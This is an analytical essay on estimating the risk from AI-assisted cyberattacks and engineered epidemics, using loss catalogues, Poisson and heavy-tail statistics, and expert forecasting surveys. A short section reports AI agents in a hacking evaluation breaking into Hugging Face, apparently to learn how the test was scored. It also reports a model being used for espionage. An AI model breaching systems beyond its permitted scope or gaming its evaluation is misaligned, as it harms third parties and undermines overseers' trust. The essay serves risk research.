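No government or insurer keeps an agreed register of cyber losses. Johansmeyer built his catalogue of cyber catastrophes by searching the web, starting with popular articles on the worst computer viruses and following their sources. He found 93 loss estimates in 20 sources and chose one for each event. He included only events with losses of at least $800 million in 2025 dollars, and he left out attacks on a single victim, however expensive.

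Johansmeyer often found it hard to choose a loss figure. For the Chernobyl virus of 1998, his estimates ranged from $250 million to "several billions", and he calls the $1 billion he used "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". The creator of Melissa admitted in a plea agreement to more than $80 million of damage, but Johansmeyer treated that figure as an outlier and used $1.3 billion. For MOVEit, a 2023 theft of data through file-transfer software, published estimates went as high as $15.8 billion. He chose $1 billion because private conversations with insurance executives had pointed to that amount, according to The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*.

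By his figures, the 24 events cost $356 billion. Two of them, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, account for 41% of that, almost the same as the Black Death's share of deaths in Cirillo and Taleb's list of epidemics. This concentration suggests a heavy tail, although the estimates for the largest losses are also the least reliable.

Many of the early figures come from Mi2g, a British security company that never published its method. Johansmeyer considers Mi2g credible, but Halstead and Righetti do not, and they wouldn't be surprised if the estimates before 2005 were at least ten times too high. They cite a comparison by Gallaher and colleagues (2006), in which Mi2g's data implied that damage from major attacks rose 46-fold between 1999 and 2003, while losses in a large American survey of organisations rose only 1.6-fold. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates of the damage from the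 SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

The table shows how much depends on these early figures. The last column divides every loss before 2005 by ten.

| Years | Events | Total loss (2025 dollars) | Total if early losses are ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998–2004 | 14 | $293 billion | $29 billion |
| 2007–2008 | 3 | $39 billion | $39 billion |
| 2013 | 1 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
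| 2017 | 2 | $18 billion | $18 billion |
| 2023–2024 | 4 | $5 billion | $5 billion |

The last column gives little support to Johansmeyer's conclusion that cyber catastrophes have become rarer and much less severe. Only seven of the first fourteen events would still reach $800 million, and those seven would cost $3.9 billion on average, the same as the six events since 2017. The number of infected computers is separate evidence that large worms became rarer, so that part of the decline is probably real, but the fall in cost per event is much less certain.

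Sources also disagree about where NotPetya ranks. The US government called it "the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history", but the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* disputes that description. It is tenth in Johansmeyer's catalogue, while Halstead and Righetti think that it and WannaCry may have been the most costly ever. A forecaster estimating how often cyberattacks do $10 billion of damage could therefore count ten since 1998, or only one or two, depending on the source.

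The catalogue also includes an accident in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world. Estimates of the cost range from $1 billion to $5.4 billion. Johansmeyer chose $1.7 billion, partly because the highest figure was hard to reconcile with insurers' estimates of their own losses. The chosen figure works out to about $200 per computer, compared with several thousand dollars or more for the worms of 2017. CrowdStrike's update left the data intact, so companies could get most machines working again without rebuilding them.

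The outage is useful evidence of how far a fault in widely used software can spread, but like a laboratory accident, it provides almost no information about how often someone will attempt an attack.

### Ordinary cybercrime

Most losses from cybercrime come from very many small crimes. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) reviewed 27 estimates of the worldwide annual cost, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* combined three sources into its own estimate. A survey of British businesses, scaled up to the world, gave about $200 billion. An American survey of individuals gave another $200 billion, and spending on security added about $100 billion. The total is $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

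Unlike police figures, surveys include victims who never reported the crime. But GovAI had to assume that losses in other countries, adjusted for GDP, resemble those in Britain and the United States. It also left out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputation, which are hard to value.

If AI raised cybercrime by 20%, the extra cost would be about $100 billion a year, enough to reach some AI companies' damage thresholds. GovAI concludes that nobody could detect such an increase directly in the data. The uncertainty interval for the total cost is nine times as wide as the increase, so researchers who repeated the estimate a year later could easily get a lower total even if crime had risen.

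Under-reporting and changing definitions make the trend harder to follow. In an American survey from the early 2000s, 20% of organisations admitted that they did not report every intrusion to the police. Respondents also had no common way of calculating costs, such as the value of employees' lost time. Official definitions of cybercrime have also changed, and counting more kinds of online fraud raises recorded losses even if criminals do nothing new. Losses reported to the FBI, which some forecasters use as a measure, can rise just because more victims come forward.

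Catastrophes are a small part of these totals. Johansmeyer's 24 events average about $13 billion a year, less than 3% of GovAI's estimate for ordinary cybercrime. Even if their frequency doubled, the annual total would hardly change. GovAI suggests watching for more specific signs of AI use, such as AI-generated code in malware and discussion of AI tools on criminal forums. These could show that criminals are adopting AI, but not how much harm this adds.

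### Incidents involving AI in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Anthropic's model Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic said that Claude did most of the work and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Halstead and Righetti ran a second round of their survey partly so that respondents could consider this report.

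In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later reported that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

Both incidents were far smaller than the worms of 2017, which disabled hundreds of thousands of computers, but they matter more as new kinds of event. In the espionage campaign, AI did work that would otherwise have needed a team of skilled hackers. No person chose the target in the Hugging Face attack, so a risk model that starts by counting the people who want to cause harm would miss that kind of attack.

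Incidents like these two would probably not appear in the loss records, even if they became much more common. Johansmeyer excludes attacks on a single victim, which rules out the Hugging Face incident however large the loss. GovAI excludes stolen intellectual property and damage to national security, which are the main harms from espionage. The records could therefore stay the same even if AI systems became far more capable of carrying out attacks.

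### How quickly the record goes out of date

Verisk's *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, written for insurers, warns that rapid technological change can make past cyber events a less useful guide. WannaCry, for example, could not spread among up-to-date computers today, whereas the 1918 influenza virus could still infect people. WannaCry worked only on Windows 8 and earlier versions, and Microsoft said it knew of no infected computer running Windows 10. Current security software can also recognise suspicious behaviour in a program it has never seen. According to Google, attackers would probably need to combine three or four software flaws to do what one flaw allowed in 2017.

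Some changes have increased the risk. More of the economy depends on software than in 2017, and cryptocurrencies have made ransoms easier to collect. Halstead and Righetti also counted newly discovered flaws that attackers were already using and that were powerful enough to support a worm like WannaCry. They found about one a year from 2020 to 2024 and around five in 2025. An AI model classified the flaws and no outside expert has checked the results, so the increase is tentative. If it is real, even the early 2020s may be a poor guide to the present.

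Pandemic researchers have a similar problem with old data, but they have many more events. Marani and colleagues still had 395 epidemics after leaving out the later ones. If a cyber forecaster discards everything before Windows updates became the default, only ten events remain in Johansmeyer's catalogue. One is the CrowdStrike accident, and only two are worms that destroyed or encrypted data.

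## What can be inferred from two events, or from none?

Two destructive worms are a tiny sample, but they are enough to estimate a rough yearly rate. Halstead and Righetti counted the worms that destroyed or encrypted data and did at least $1 billion of damage between 2009 and 2025. Only WannaCry and NotPetya qualified. Assuming a constant chance of such an attack, they estimated it at "around 13%" a year. They took the damage from the two worms to be about $1 billion and $10 billion, which gave an expected loss on the order of $1 billion a year.

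Both results are rounded up. Two worms in 17 calendar years is a rate of 11.8% a year, and $11 billion spread over 17 years is $0.65 billion a year. The rounding error is tiny compared with the uncertainty from having only two events.

### The interval around 13%

The usual model for rare events is the Poisson model, in which events happen independently at a constant average rate λ. The probability of exactly n events in T years is (λT)^n × e^(−λT) / n!. At a rate of 2/17 a year, the probability of exactly two worms in 17 years is 27%. It is 15% at a rate of 0.05 and 13% at a rate of 0.25. Two worms would therefore be unsurprising under rates that differ by a factor of five.

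To get an interval, a Bayesian statistician starts with a prior, a distribution over the possible rates λ before seeing the data, and multiplies it by the probability of the data at each rate. The Jeffreys prior, proportional to 1/√λ, is a common choice when there is little other information. Multiplying it by the probability of two worms in 17 years gives a curve proportional to λ^1.5 × e^(−17λ). This is a gamma distribution with shape 2.5 and rate 17. Its mean is 2.5 events per 17 years, with the two worms contributing 2 and the prior 0.5.

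The mean of that distribution is 0.15 worms a year, and the 90% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.33. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one worm every thirty years to one every three. Averaged over the whole distribution, the chance of at least one worm in the coming year is 1 − (17/18)^2.5, or 13%.

Statisticians have many other ways to calculate such an interval. Nadarajah, Alizadeh and Bagheri compared seventeen in *Interval Estimators for Poisson Mean*, and which they recommend depends on the sample size and the mean. A standard method that needs no prior gives 0.02 to 0.37 for the worms, so the choice of method matters less here than the choice of what to count.

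No worm on this scale appeared between 2018 and 2025. At a constant rate of 2/17 a year, an eight-year gap has a 39% chance, so this one is weak evidence that the danger has passed.

### Two worms from one leak

The Poisson model assumes that events are independent, but both worms relied on the same leak and came out less than two months apart. Two unrelated worms released at random times in a 17-year period would have about a 2% chance of coming out within two months of each other.

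A forecaster can instead count the leak and everything that followed from it as one event. The table shows the same calculation for one event and for none, since the record might have contained no events if the leak had never happened.

| What counts | Events in 17 years | Mean yearly rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each worm | 2 | 0.15 | 0.03 to 0.33 |
| The leak and its two worms together | 1 | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.23 |
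| No leak, no worms | 0 | 0.03 | 0.0001 to 0.11 |

The middle row also applies to worms that cost at least $10 billion, since only NotPetya cost that much. One leak changes the mean rate by a factor of five, and the history of worms contains no information about how often intelligence agencies lose their tools.

Combining the worms into one event doesn't change the average yearly loss, because the single event cost $11 billion, but it does change how often losses fall in the same year. If worms struck independently at a rate of 2/17 a year, two would strike in the same year about once in 160 years. If a leak happens once in 17 years and each leak produces two worms, an insurer should expect a double loss about ten times as often. An AI system able to write such tools would reach many attackers at once, much as the leak did, so a forecast that treats AI-assisted attacks as independent would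 probably understate losses in the worst years.

Assuming a constant rate is no safer. Johansmeyer's list has 13 worms from the six years up to 2004, about two a year. Even if half of them don't belong on the list, the rate fell roughly tenfold afterwards, and it could rise again just as quickly. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) describe a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent in early 2025 to extort 17 organisations in one month. They argue that an attack's complexity no longer shows how skilled the attacker is. The rate for 2009 to 2025 comes almost entirely from years when a complex attack still indicated a skilled attacker.

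### When nothing has happened

If both pandemics of disputed origin were natural, no human-caused epidemic has killed more than 100,000 people in the roughly eighty years since the Second World War.

If the yearly chance of such an epidemic is p, the chance of T years without one is (1 − p)^T. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance is 5%, so (1 − p)^T = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives T × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/T. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) derives it this way. Medical researchers use it when, for example, a drug trial has found no cases of a side effect.

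For eighty years the bound is 3/80, or a little under 4% a year. Both median expert forecasts in the epidemic survey are well below that, at 0.3% and, if AI matches top virologists, 1.5%. If the true chance since the war had been 1.5% a year, there would still have been a 30% chance of seeing no such event, compared with 79% at 0.3% a year. The empty record therefore favours the lower figure by only 2.6 to 1.

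*Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) uses the same formula in reverse to find how many trials without an event would justify claiming that the chance is below a chosen level. Claiming that the annual chance is below 1.5% would require 199 years without an event.

With no events, the best estimate of the rate, as distinct from an upper bound, depends heavily on the prior. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives a mean of 1/T, where T is the length of the record, as *Ratio of counts vs ratio of rates in Poisson processes* (2020) shows. For eighty years that is 1.25% a year. The Jeffreys prior gives half that, about 0.6%, and no evidence favours one prior over the other. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (2023) addresses the same problem for robot failures that have never happened.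 It states only the few things that engineers can defend about the rate, then reports the range of estimates across every prior that fits them.

A prior can also represent an expert's judgement, and eighty years of data can correct a tentative judgement but do little to change a firm one. Suppose two forecasters in 1945 expected human-caused epidemics at rates of 0.3% and 1.5% a year, each with very wide uncertainty (a gamma distribution with shape one half). After eighty years without such an epidemic, their estimates would be 0.2% and 0.44%, narrowing the gap between them from a factor of five to about a factor of two. A third forecaster, as sure of the 1.5% as if they had seen five epidemics in 333 years, would lower it only to 1.2%.

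If people caused either of the two disputed pandemics, the count is one and the Jeffreys mean triples to 1.9% a year.

### Why the average past loss misleads

A forecaster calculates expected loss by multiplying the rate of events by the average loss per event. When losses have a heavy-tailed distribution, that average is even harder to estimate than the rate.

In a Pareto distribution, the simplest heavy-tailed distribution, the probability that a loss exceeds x is (L/x)^α, where L is the smallest loss that counts. If we divide losses into tenfold bands, such as $1 billion to $10 billion and $10 billion to $100 billion, the losses in each band are ten times as large as in the one before and 10^α times less likely, so the band contributes 10^(1−α) times as much to the average. If α is 2, each band adds a tenth as much as the one before, and the sum converges quickly. If α is 1, every band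 adds the same amount. If α is 0.62, as in Cirillo and Taleb's fit to epidemic deaths, each band adds 2.4 times as much as the one before, and the sum grows without limit unless something caps the losses.

When α is above one, the mean loss is αL/(α − 1), where L is the smallest possible loss. At α = 1.1 the mean is 11 times L, although half of all events cause losses of less than twice L. If two events are on record, there is an 86% chance that both losses are below the true mean, in which case their average is too low and a forecaster would have no way to notice.

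The next table applies this to worms that cost at least $1 billion, using a rate of 2/17 a year. The first cap, $150 billion, is the rough upper limit that Halstead and Righetti use for a worm today, and the second is arbitrary. Any loss above a cap counts as equal to that cap.

| Exponent α | Average cost per worm, capped at $150 billion | Average cost per worm, capped at $1 trillion | Expected loss per year |
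|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $2.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $0.2 billion |
| 1.5 | $2.8 billion | $2.9 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 1.1 | $4.9 billion | $6.0 billion | $0.6–0.7 billion |
| 0.62 | $16 billion | $35 billion | $1.9–4.1 billion |

The expected loss varies by a factor of about twenty, and data from the two worms don't narrow that range much. Losses of $1 billion and $10 billion are only 2.3 times as likely under an exponent of 0.62 as under an exponent of 2. Halstead and Righetti's figure of about $1 billion a year is somewhere in the middle of the range.

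We have reason to expect heavy tails from anything that spreads by copying itself. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) points out that an epidemic's death toll can vary enormously even when its growth varies only modestly. WannaCry doubled about every 1.2 hours. If defenders are equally likely to stop such a worm in any given hour, however long it has been spreading, the number of infected computers follows a Pareto distribution, with α equal to 1.7 divided by the average number of hours it takes to stop the worm. If that average is more than 1.7 hours, α is below one. The tail ends only when the worm starts to run out of computers to infect.

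### An average that the data cannot settle

An epidemic can't kill more people than are alive, so the average death toll must be finite even if a fitted curve implies otherwise. Cirillo and Taleb therefore set an upper limit H of 7.7 billion deaths, the world's population in 2020. They then replaced each death toll y with L − H × ln((H − y)/(H − L)), where L is a small lower limit. The formula barely changes any toll on record. The Black Death's 137.5 million, for example, becomes about 138.7 million. But a toll of 7 billion would become 18.5 billion, and a toll equal to the whole population would become infinite. Because the transformed tolls have no upper limit, Cirillo and Taleb could properly fit a curve that has none, then convert the result back to real deaths.

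The average calculated from the fitted curve is called a shadow mean because it includes disasters that the curve implies but that have not happened. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with an average of 13.9 million in the record. Including smaller epidemics lowers the overall mean to 7 million, compared with 4.9 million from simple averaging.

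The correction's accuracy depends on the estimate of the exponent, which is uncertain. Cirillo and Taleb report the exponent as 1/α and estimate it at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52. The unlimited curve has an infinite mean if 1/α is above 1, and the estimate is only 1.2 standard errors above 1. They concede that more data might point to a finite mean, but argue that sample averages would be unreliable even then.

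Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, questions whether the data show a power law at all. He generated artificial death tolls from a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the toll follows a bell curve, and could not distinguish their statistics from those of the real tolls. A log-normal distribution always has a finite mean. As an illustration, a log-normal curve with the same median and mean as the 72 epidemics gives a 19% chance that an epidemic on the list kills more than a million people, close to the 22% from Cirillo and Taleb's curve. For a billion deaths, where there are no data, the chances are 0.05% and 0.4%, an eightfold difference.

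Writing on pandemic forecasting, Taleb (2020) argues that single-number forecasts of heavy-tailed quantities violate "both common sense and probability theory". This is persuasive for average losses but less so for the probability that losses exceed a threshold, because one enormous event can multiply an average many times over but adds only one to the count of events above the threshold. The chance of more than 100,000 deaths is therefore much easier to estimate from a sparse record than the expected number of deaths.

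### Replaying events with worse luck

Forecasters can learn more from a short record by asking how past events might have gone differently, as Halstead and Righetti did in their $100 billion estimate for worst-case versions of the 2017 worms.

Their result concerns severity. Using it in a forecast also requires the probability q that a worm of this kind is that severe, which they do not estimate. At the historical rate, the expected loss is $0.8 billion a year if q is 1%, $1.8 billion if q is 10%, and $6.2 billion if q is 50%. The record of two worms, both of which fell short of the worst case, is compatible with all three values of q.

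A replay also assumes that only one or two things change. A researcher who replays events only with worse luck will overstate the risk, for example by imagining WannaCry without its kill switch but not without the leak that made the flaw easier for the attackers to use.

Near misses can also add to the number of trials. By Halstead and Righetti's tentative count, attackers were found using about nine flaws powerful enough for a major worm between 2020 and 2025, and none led to one. The exact form of the rule of three puts the upper bound on the chance of a major worm at 28% per flaw. This assumes that every flaw had the same chance of leading to one, which was not the case. The exploits were mostly developed by Western governments and companies that sell spyware to states. Both had good reason to stay hidden, so their restraint is poor evidence of what a criminal or a terrorist would do with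 the same exploit.

### Simulated catalogues

Insurers face the same shortage of data for earthquakes and hurricanes, so their catastrophe modellers build a catalogue of thousands of hypothetical disasters, give each a yearly rate, and calculate the damage from a database of what is exposed and how easily it is damaged. A computer then draws events from the catalogue to simulate many thousands of years. Madhav and colleagues, for example, simulated 100,000 versions of one year of epidemics.

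The three worm scenarios from Lloyd's show how modellers calculate the loss for one entry. According to Halstead and Righetti, Lloyd's started with a dataset of the world's companies by size and sector. It then scored each sector's vulnerability, and in the mildest scenario the worm infected 1–9% of companies, depending on the sector. It reached about 15% of computers in the median infected company. Lloyd's then added $350 per device for cleanup, a much larger amount for lost business, and a multiplier for the effects on customers and suppliers. The total was $85 billion, including $26 billion in indirect losses.

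Some of those inputs are hard to check. Halstead and Righetti could not tell what the estimates of lost business were based on or how Lloyd's had calculated the multiplier. Lloyd's also assumed a worm could infect at most roughly 40% of a company's computers, yet NotPetya infected 90% of the computers at one Ukrainian bank. Lloyd's describes its scenarios as unlikely but plausible, without giving the rates that a catalogue needs for every entry.

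A small invented catalogue shows why the rates matter. Suppose that worms costing $1 billion, $10 billion and $150 billion occur at rates of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.002 a year. The expected loss is $0.1 billion plus $0.2 billion plus $0.3 billion, or $0.6 billion a year, and half of it comes from a worm expected once in 500 years. A simulation of 100,000 years would contain about 200 of those worms and would reproduce their frequency to within about 14%. But it would provide no evidence that the frequency is right, because the modeller chose the rate of 0.002. Geological evidence can constrain such a rate for earthquakes, but the rate for worms depends on what a few governments and criminal groups decide to do.

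### Where AI would enter the calculation

Each of these methods can include an effect of AI, but none can measure it. A modeller can double the rate of every attack in a catalogue to represent AI, and the expected loss will double because of that choice. Replays are more suggestive. Halstead and Righetti note that AI could help attackers avoid coding errors like WannaCry's, find flaws that have no fix yet, and bring in people who want to do as much damage as possible. These are reasons to think that more worms would reach the $100 billion range, but they don't show how many more.

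Suppose AI multiplies the old rate λ by some factor u. The worms of 2017 came before any AI system that could have helped with them, so their number depends on λ alone. Counting them narrows the range for λ but provides no evidence about u. That evidence can come only from how many attacks occur after AI becomes useful to attackers, and it accumulates slowly. One year without an attack would favour "no change" over a tripling of the rate by only 1.3 to 1.

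## How have experts estimated the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic?

Researchers can't determine from the historical record how much AI adds to the risk of an epidemic, so they have asked specialists and skilled forecasters to estimate it. Two studies from 2025 give the most detailed numbers. Williams and colleagues surveyed 68 people about human-caused epidemics of every kind, and Righetti modeled attacks by individuals and very small groups. Both estimate that the yearly risk is well below 1% and would rise five- to sevenfold if AI reached certain capabilities. The two studies share people and data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

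### Earlier polls

Righetti reports that experts in the 2005 Lugar survey put the chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years at 50%. That is about 13% a year. The figure combines four kinds of weapon, so it is not an estimate of the risk of an epidemic.

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which the Forecasting Research Institute had superforecasters and experts debate forecasts of threats to humanity. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Williams and the institute, reports the biological forecasts. The median superforecaster gave a 0.8% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 10% of humanity within five years at some point before 2100. The median biorisk expert gave 3%. Spread evenly over the rest of the century, these chances come to about 0.01% and 0.04%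 a year. For human extinction, the median superforecaster gave 0.01% and the median expert gave 1%.

Only 14 of the participants were biorisk experts. Eight of them were graduate students, and only seven of the 14 completed the final survey. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, so these experts were probably more worried than biorisk experts in general.

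The tournament also asked about particular routes to harm, and experts and superforecasters mostly agreed on these. Compared with superforecasters, experts expected fewer biological attacks that killed at least 100,000 people but thought a far larger catastrophe was more likely. Williams suggests that one or both groups may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for each route. The experts may also have been thinking of routes that the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen by itself. The organisers kept the catastrophe questions out of the debates for fear of spreading dangerous ideas, so nobody had to defend those estimates.

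### The 2025 survey

Williams and colleagues recruited 46 experts from leading molecular biology laboratories, a consortium of engineering biologists, think tanks, and workshops on AI and biosecurity. Of these, 27 had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The other 22 participants were superforecasters.

Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a stated capability when evaluated in early 2026. In one scenario, AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In another, AI does well on long written questions about biological threats. Participants also considered AI that enables 10% or 50% of non-experts to make a living influenza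 virus.

The median expert's forecast rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, and several other capabilities raised it by a similar amount. Superforecasters gave similar answers. The median was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza.

The last figure is odd because making a virus is much closer to an attack than answering questions about laboratory work, yet the forecast was higher for the written test. The difference may be noise, since each median comes from 46 people. Participants may also have taken a high test score as a sign that AI would be good at many other things. Either way, the survey is better evidence that experts expect capable AI to raise the risk severalfold than of how they rank individual capabilities.

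The 0.3% figure, which Williams and colleagues call a baseline, is the participants' overall forecast for 2028, so it already includes whatever risk they expected AI to add by then. Suppose one forecaster gave both medians, 0.3% overall and 1.5% if AI passes the test. That forecaster could give AI at most a 20% chance of passing in time, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. With a 10% chance of passing, the risk without the capability would be about 0.17%, and the capability would multiply it by nine rather than five.

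### How far apart the answers were

The intervals in the survey's published charts show how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how much the experts disagreed.

A later survey shows the disagreement more clearly. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists how likely it was that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, or one such outbreak in 20,000 years, and a quarter gave 1% or more.

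This second 0.3% is hard to reconcile with the first survey. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, months before Parry and colleagues began their work. If forecasters had applied the earlier conditional forecast, the new median for 2028 should have been close to 1.5%. The new question was even slightly broader, because it also counted outbreaks that were costly but less deadly. The two surveys had different participants, so the second group may have been less worried. A test result may also look less alarming once it has happened and no attacks have followed. The 1.5% is therefore a doubtful guide to what experts believe now.

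Parry and colleagues resurveyed 65 of the forecasters after a laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI for novices. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median forecast fell to 0.2%. Their median forecast was 1.3% if half of the novices in a future trial succeeded, almost the same as the first survey's 1.25% for a similar condition.

### What safeguards would change

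Williams and colleagues also asked about two kinds of safeguard. In the first, governments require the most capable AI models to be proprietary, and developers protect them against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. In the second, major economies require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. With both in place, the median expert's forecast for a world where half of non-experts can make influenza fell from 1.25% to 0.4%, which removes about nine tenths of the increase over 0.3%.

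This forecast applies only if both measures are adopted, and neither was in place when the experts answered. Righetti notes that government guidelines on DNA screening were not legally binding and that companies varied in how they followed them. The requirement for proprietary models matters because a developer can't add protections to a model that people have already downloaded.

### Six numbers for a lone attacker

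Righetti modelled attacks by one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He counted an outbreak as an epidemic if it killed more than 10,000 people within three years. His model multiplies six numbers: the number of people who could afford to try, the share who would succeed in a laboratory, the share of those who would also overcome practical obstacles, the share who would want to attack, the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does.

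He began his estimate of the number of people with American degree statistics. About 2,600 people a year earn a relevant doctorate in laboratory biology. He multiplied this by 16 to include earlier graduates, by 0.6 to count only those with enough money, and by 3.5 to include the rest of the world. The result is about 87,000, which he rounded to 100,000 and then raised to 150,000 after comparing it with private estimates. He used similar steps to estimate that there are 20 million people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) and 200 million others.

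Laboratory success means making a known virus in a working laboratory without police interference, with influenza as the benchmark. Estimates of the chance that someone with a doctorate would succeed ranged from about 11%, based on the 2025 survey, to 55–75%, in a 2024 study by Rose and colleagues. Righetti chose 20% for people with doctorates and 1% for STEM graduates.

The risk depends heavily on how long people keep trying. He estimated from past terrorist plots and the survey that the number of people still trying halves each time the effort doubles. Based on the survey's median answers, STEM graduates who persist for at least a year account for 63% of the expected successes among STEM graduates. To raise the group's overall success rate substantially, AI would therefore have to help people who would otherwise give up within a few months.

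Direct evidence on practical obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding detection, is also scarce. Righetti looked at a database in which 10 of 48 attempts by individuals to obtain a biological weapon succeeded. He also looked at plots against American presidents, of which 2 of 32 injured the target, and at sophisticated heists, of which 18 of 23 succeeded. He estimated that people with doctorates would have a 65% chance of overcoming these obstacles and that everyone else would have a 26% chance. Both estimates are higher than the success rate in the database because anyone who had already succeeded in the laboratory would probably be unusually capable.

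The share of people who would try is the hardest number to estimate. Righetti counted about two cases in thirty years where STEM graduates might have tried to cause an epidemic if they could, a rate of 0.01 per million people a year. An estimate based on attempts to assassinate American presidents was 0.1 per million. Survey answers for STEM graduates ranged from 0.01 to 100 per million, and he thought some respondents had misread the question. His rounded inputs imply about 50,000 capable STEM graduates, so a rate of 100 per million would mean five attacks a year, which the historical record clearly rules out.

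He estimated the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic by multiplying a 40% chance that a suitable pathogen is known, a 50% chance that the attacker identifies it and an 80% chance that it spreads. The product is 16%, which he rounded to 20%. The survey was little help here because its answers clustered at two extremes. He based his estimate of 2.5 million deaths on natural epidemics.

### Multiplying the numbers

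Righetti's main scenario assumes that a trial finds AI raises the share of STEM graduates who can make influenza within three months by ten percentage points, and that a second study finds AI helps them write satisfactory attack plans. The table shows his rounded inputs, with arrows where he changed them for this scenario. The fourth and last rows are products of the rows above them.

| | Biology PhDs | STEM graduates | Others |
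|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Would succeed in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.05% → 1% |
| Would overcome practical obstacles | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| People capable of an attack | 19,500 → 39,000 | 52,000 → 572,000 | 26,000 → 520,000 |
| Would try, per million a year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Yearly chance of an attack | 0.59% → 1.17% | 0.16% → 3.43% | 0.03% → 1.04% |

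The chances in the last row add up to 0.77% without further AI progress and 5.64% with it. If 20% of attacks become epidemics, the yearly risk of an epidemic is 0.15% without further progress and 1.13% with it. Righetti's simulation gave 0.15% (90% interval 0.02% to 1.4%) without further progress and 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) with it.

His summary tables describe the row on practical obstacles as the percentage who "would still be caught or stopped", but his detailed section defines the same numbers as success rates. The second reading is correct, because success rates give about 98,000 capable people, close to his figure of 89,000, while shares caught or stopped would give about 232,000. One summary table also lists 33% where the detailed table lists 26%. The 26% is the median of a log-normal distribution that fits his range of 10% to 70%. Its mean is about 32%, which may explain the 33%.

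Without AI progress, people with biology doctorates account for about three quarters of the risk. In the AI scenario, they account for about a fifth, and STEM graduates account for 61%. Safeguards aimed at trained biologists, such as laboratory background checks, would therefore cover a much smaller share of the risk.

Only part of the increase in the table comes from the trial result, and the rest comes from Righetti's other assumptions. Changing only the laboratory success rate of STEM graduates, from 1% to 11%, raises the yearly risk to 0.47%, about three times the baseline. To reach 1.13%, AI must also help the other two groups, and people outside biology must become twice as likely to try. Righetti considers both effects plausible, but the trial would measure neither. The second condition, better attack plans, does not change the estimates in the table. He assumed that AI's help with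 planning would be offset by the lower average ability of the larger group who could now succeed in a laboratory.

In a second scenario, where AI also helps find new dangerous viruses, Righetti raised the chance that an attack becomes an epidemic to 30% and the deaths to 10 million. The yearly risk rose only slightly, to 1.3%, but expected deaths rose from 14,000 to 52,000 a year.

### Why medians do not multiply exactly

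The same multiplication does not reproduce Righetti's estimates for deaths. A yearly risk of 0.15% and a toll of 2.5 million give about 3,800 expected deaths a year, but he reports 2,000, with an interval from 146 to 35,000. In the AI scenario, the product is about 28,000, but he reports 14,000.

The main reason is that some of his inputs are close to means and others are medians. He modeled the death toll as a log-normal distribution with a range from 100,000 to 10 million. Its median is 1 million deaths (the square root of 100,000 × 10 million), but its mean is about 2.7 million because a few very large epidemics pull it up. The 2.5 million in his table is therefore close to a mean, while the 2,000 is the median result of his simulation. Multiplying 0.15% by the median toll gives 1,500, much closer to the 2,000 he reports.

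Adding medians causes a similar problem. His median estimates of the chance of an attack are 0.35%, 0.1% and 0.05% for the three groups. These add up to 0.5%, but the combined figure in his table is 1%. When distributions have long upper tails, the total is high if any one group turns out to be much more dangerous than expected, so the median of the total is usually higher than the sum of the medians.

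Someone who is unsure whether the yearly risk is 0.02% or 1.4% should use the mean, which averages over all the possibilities, as their probability rather than the median. If the distribution is log-normal, Righetti's baseline interval gives a mean of about 0.4%, more than double his headline figure. The mean for the AI scenario is about 3.4%. On the same assumption, mean deaths are about 9,000 a year in the baseline and nearly 80,000 in the AI scenario.

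### What the reviewers thought

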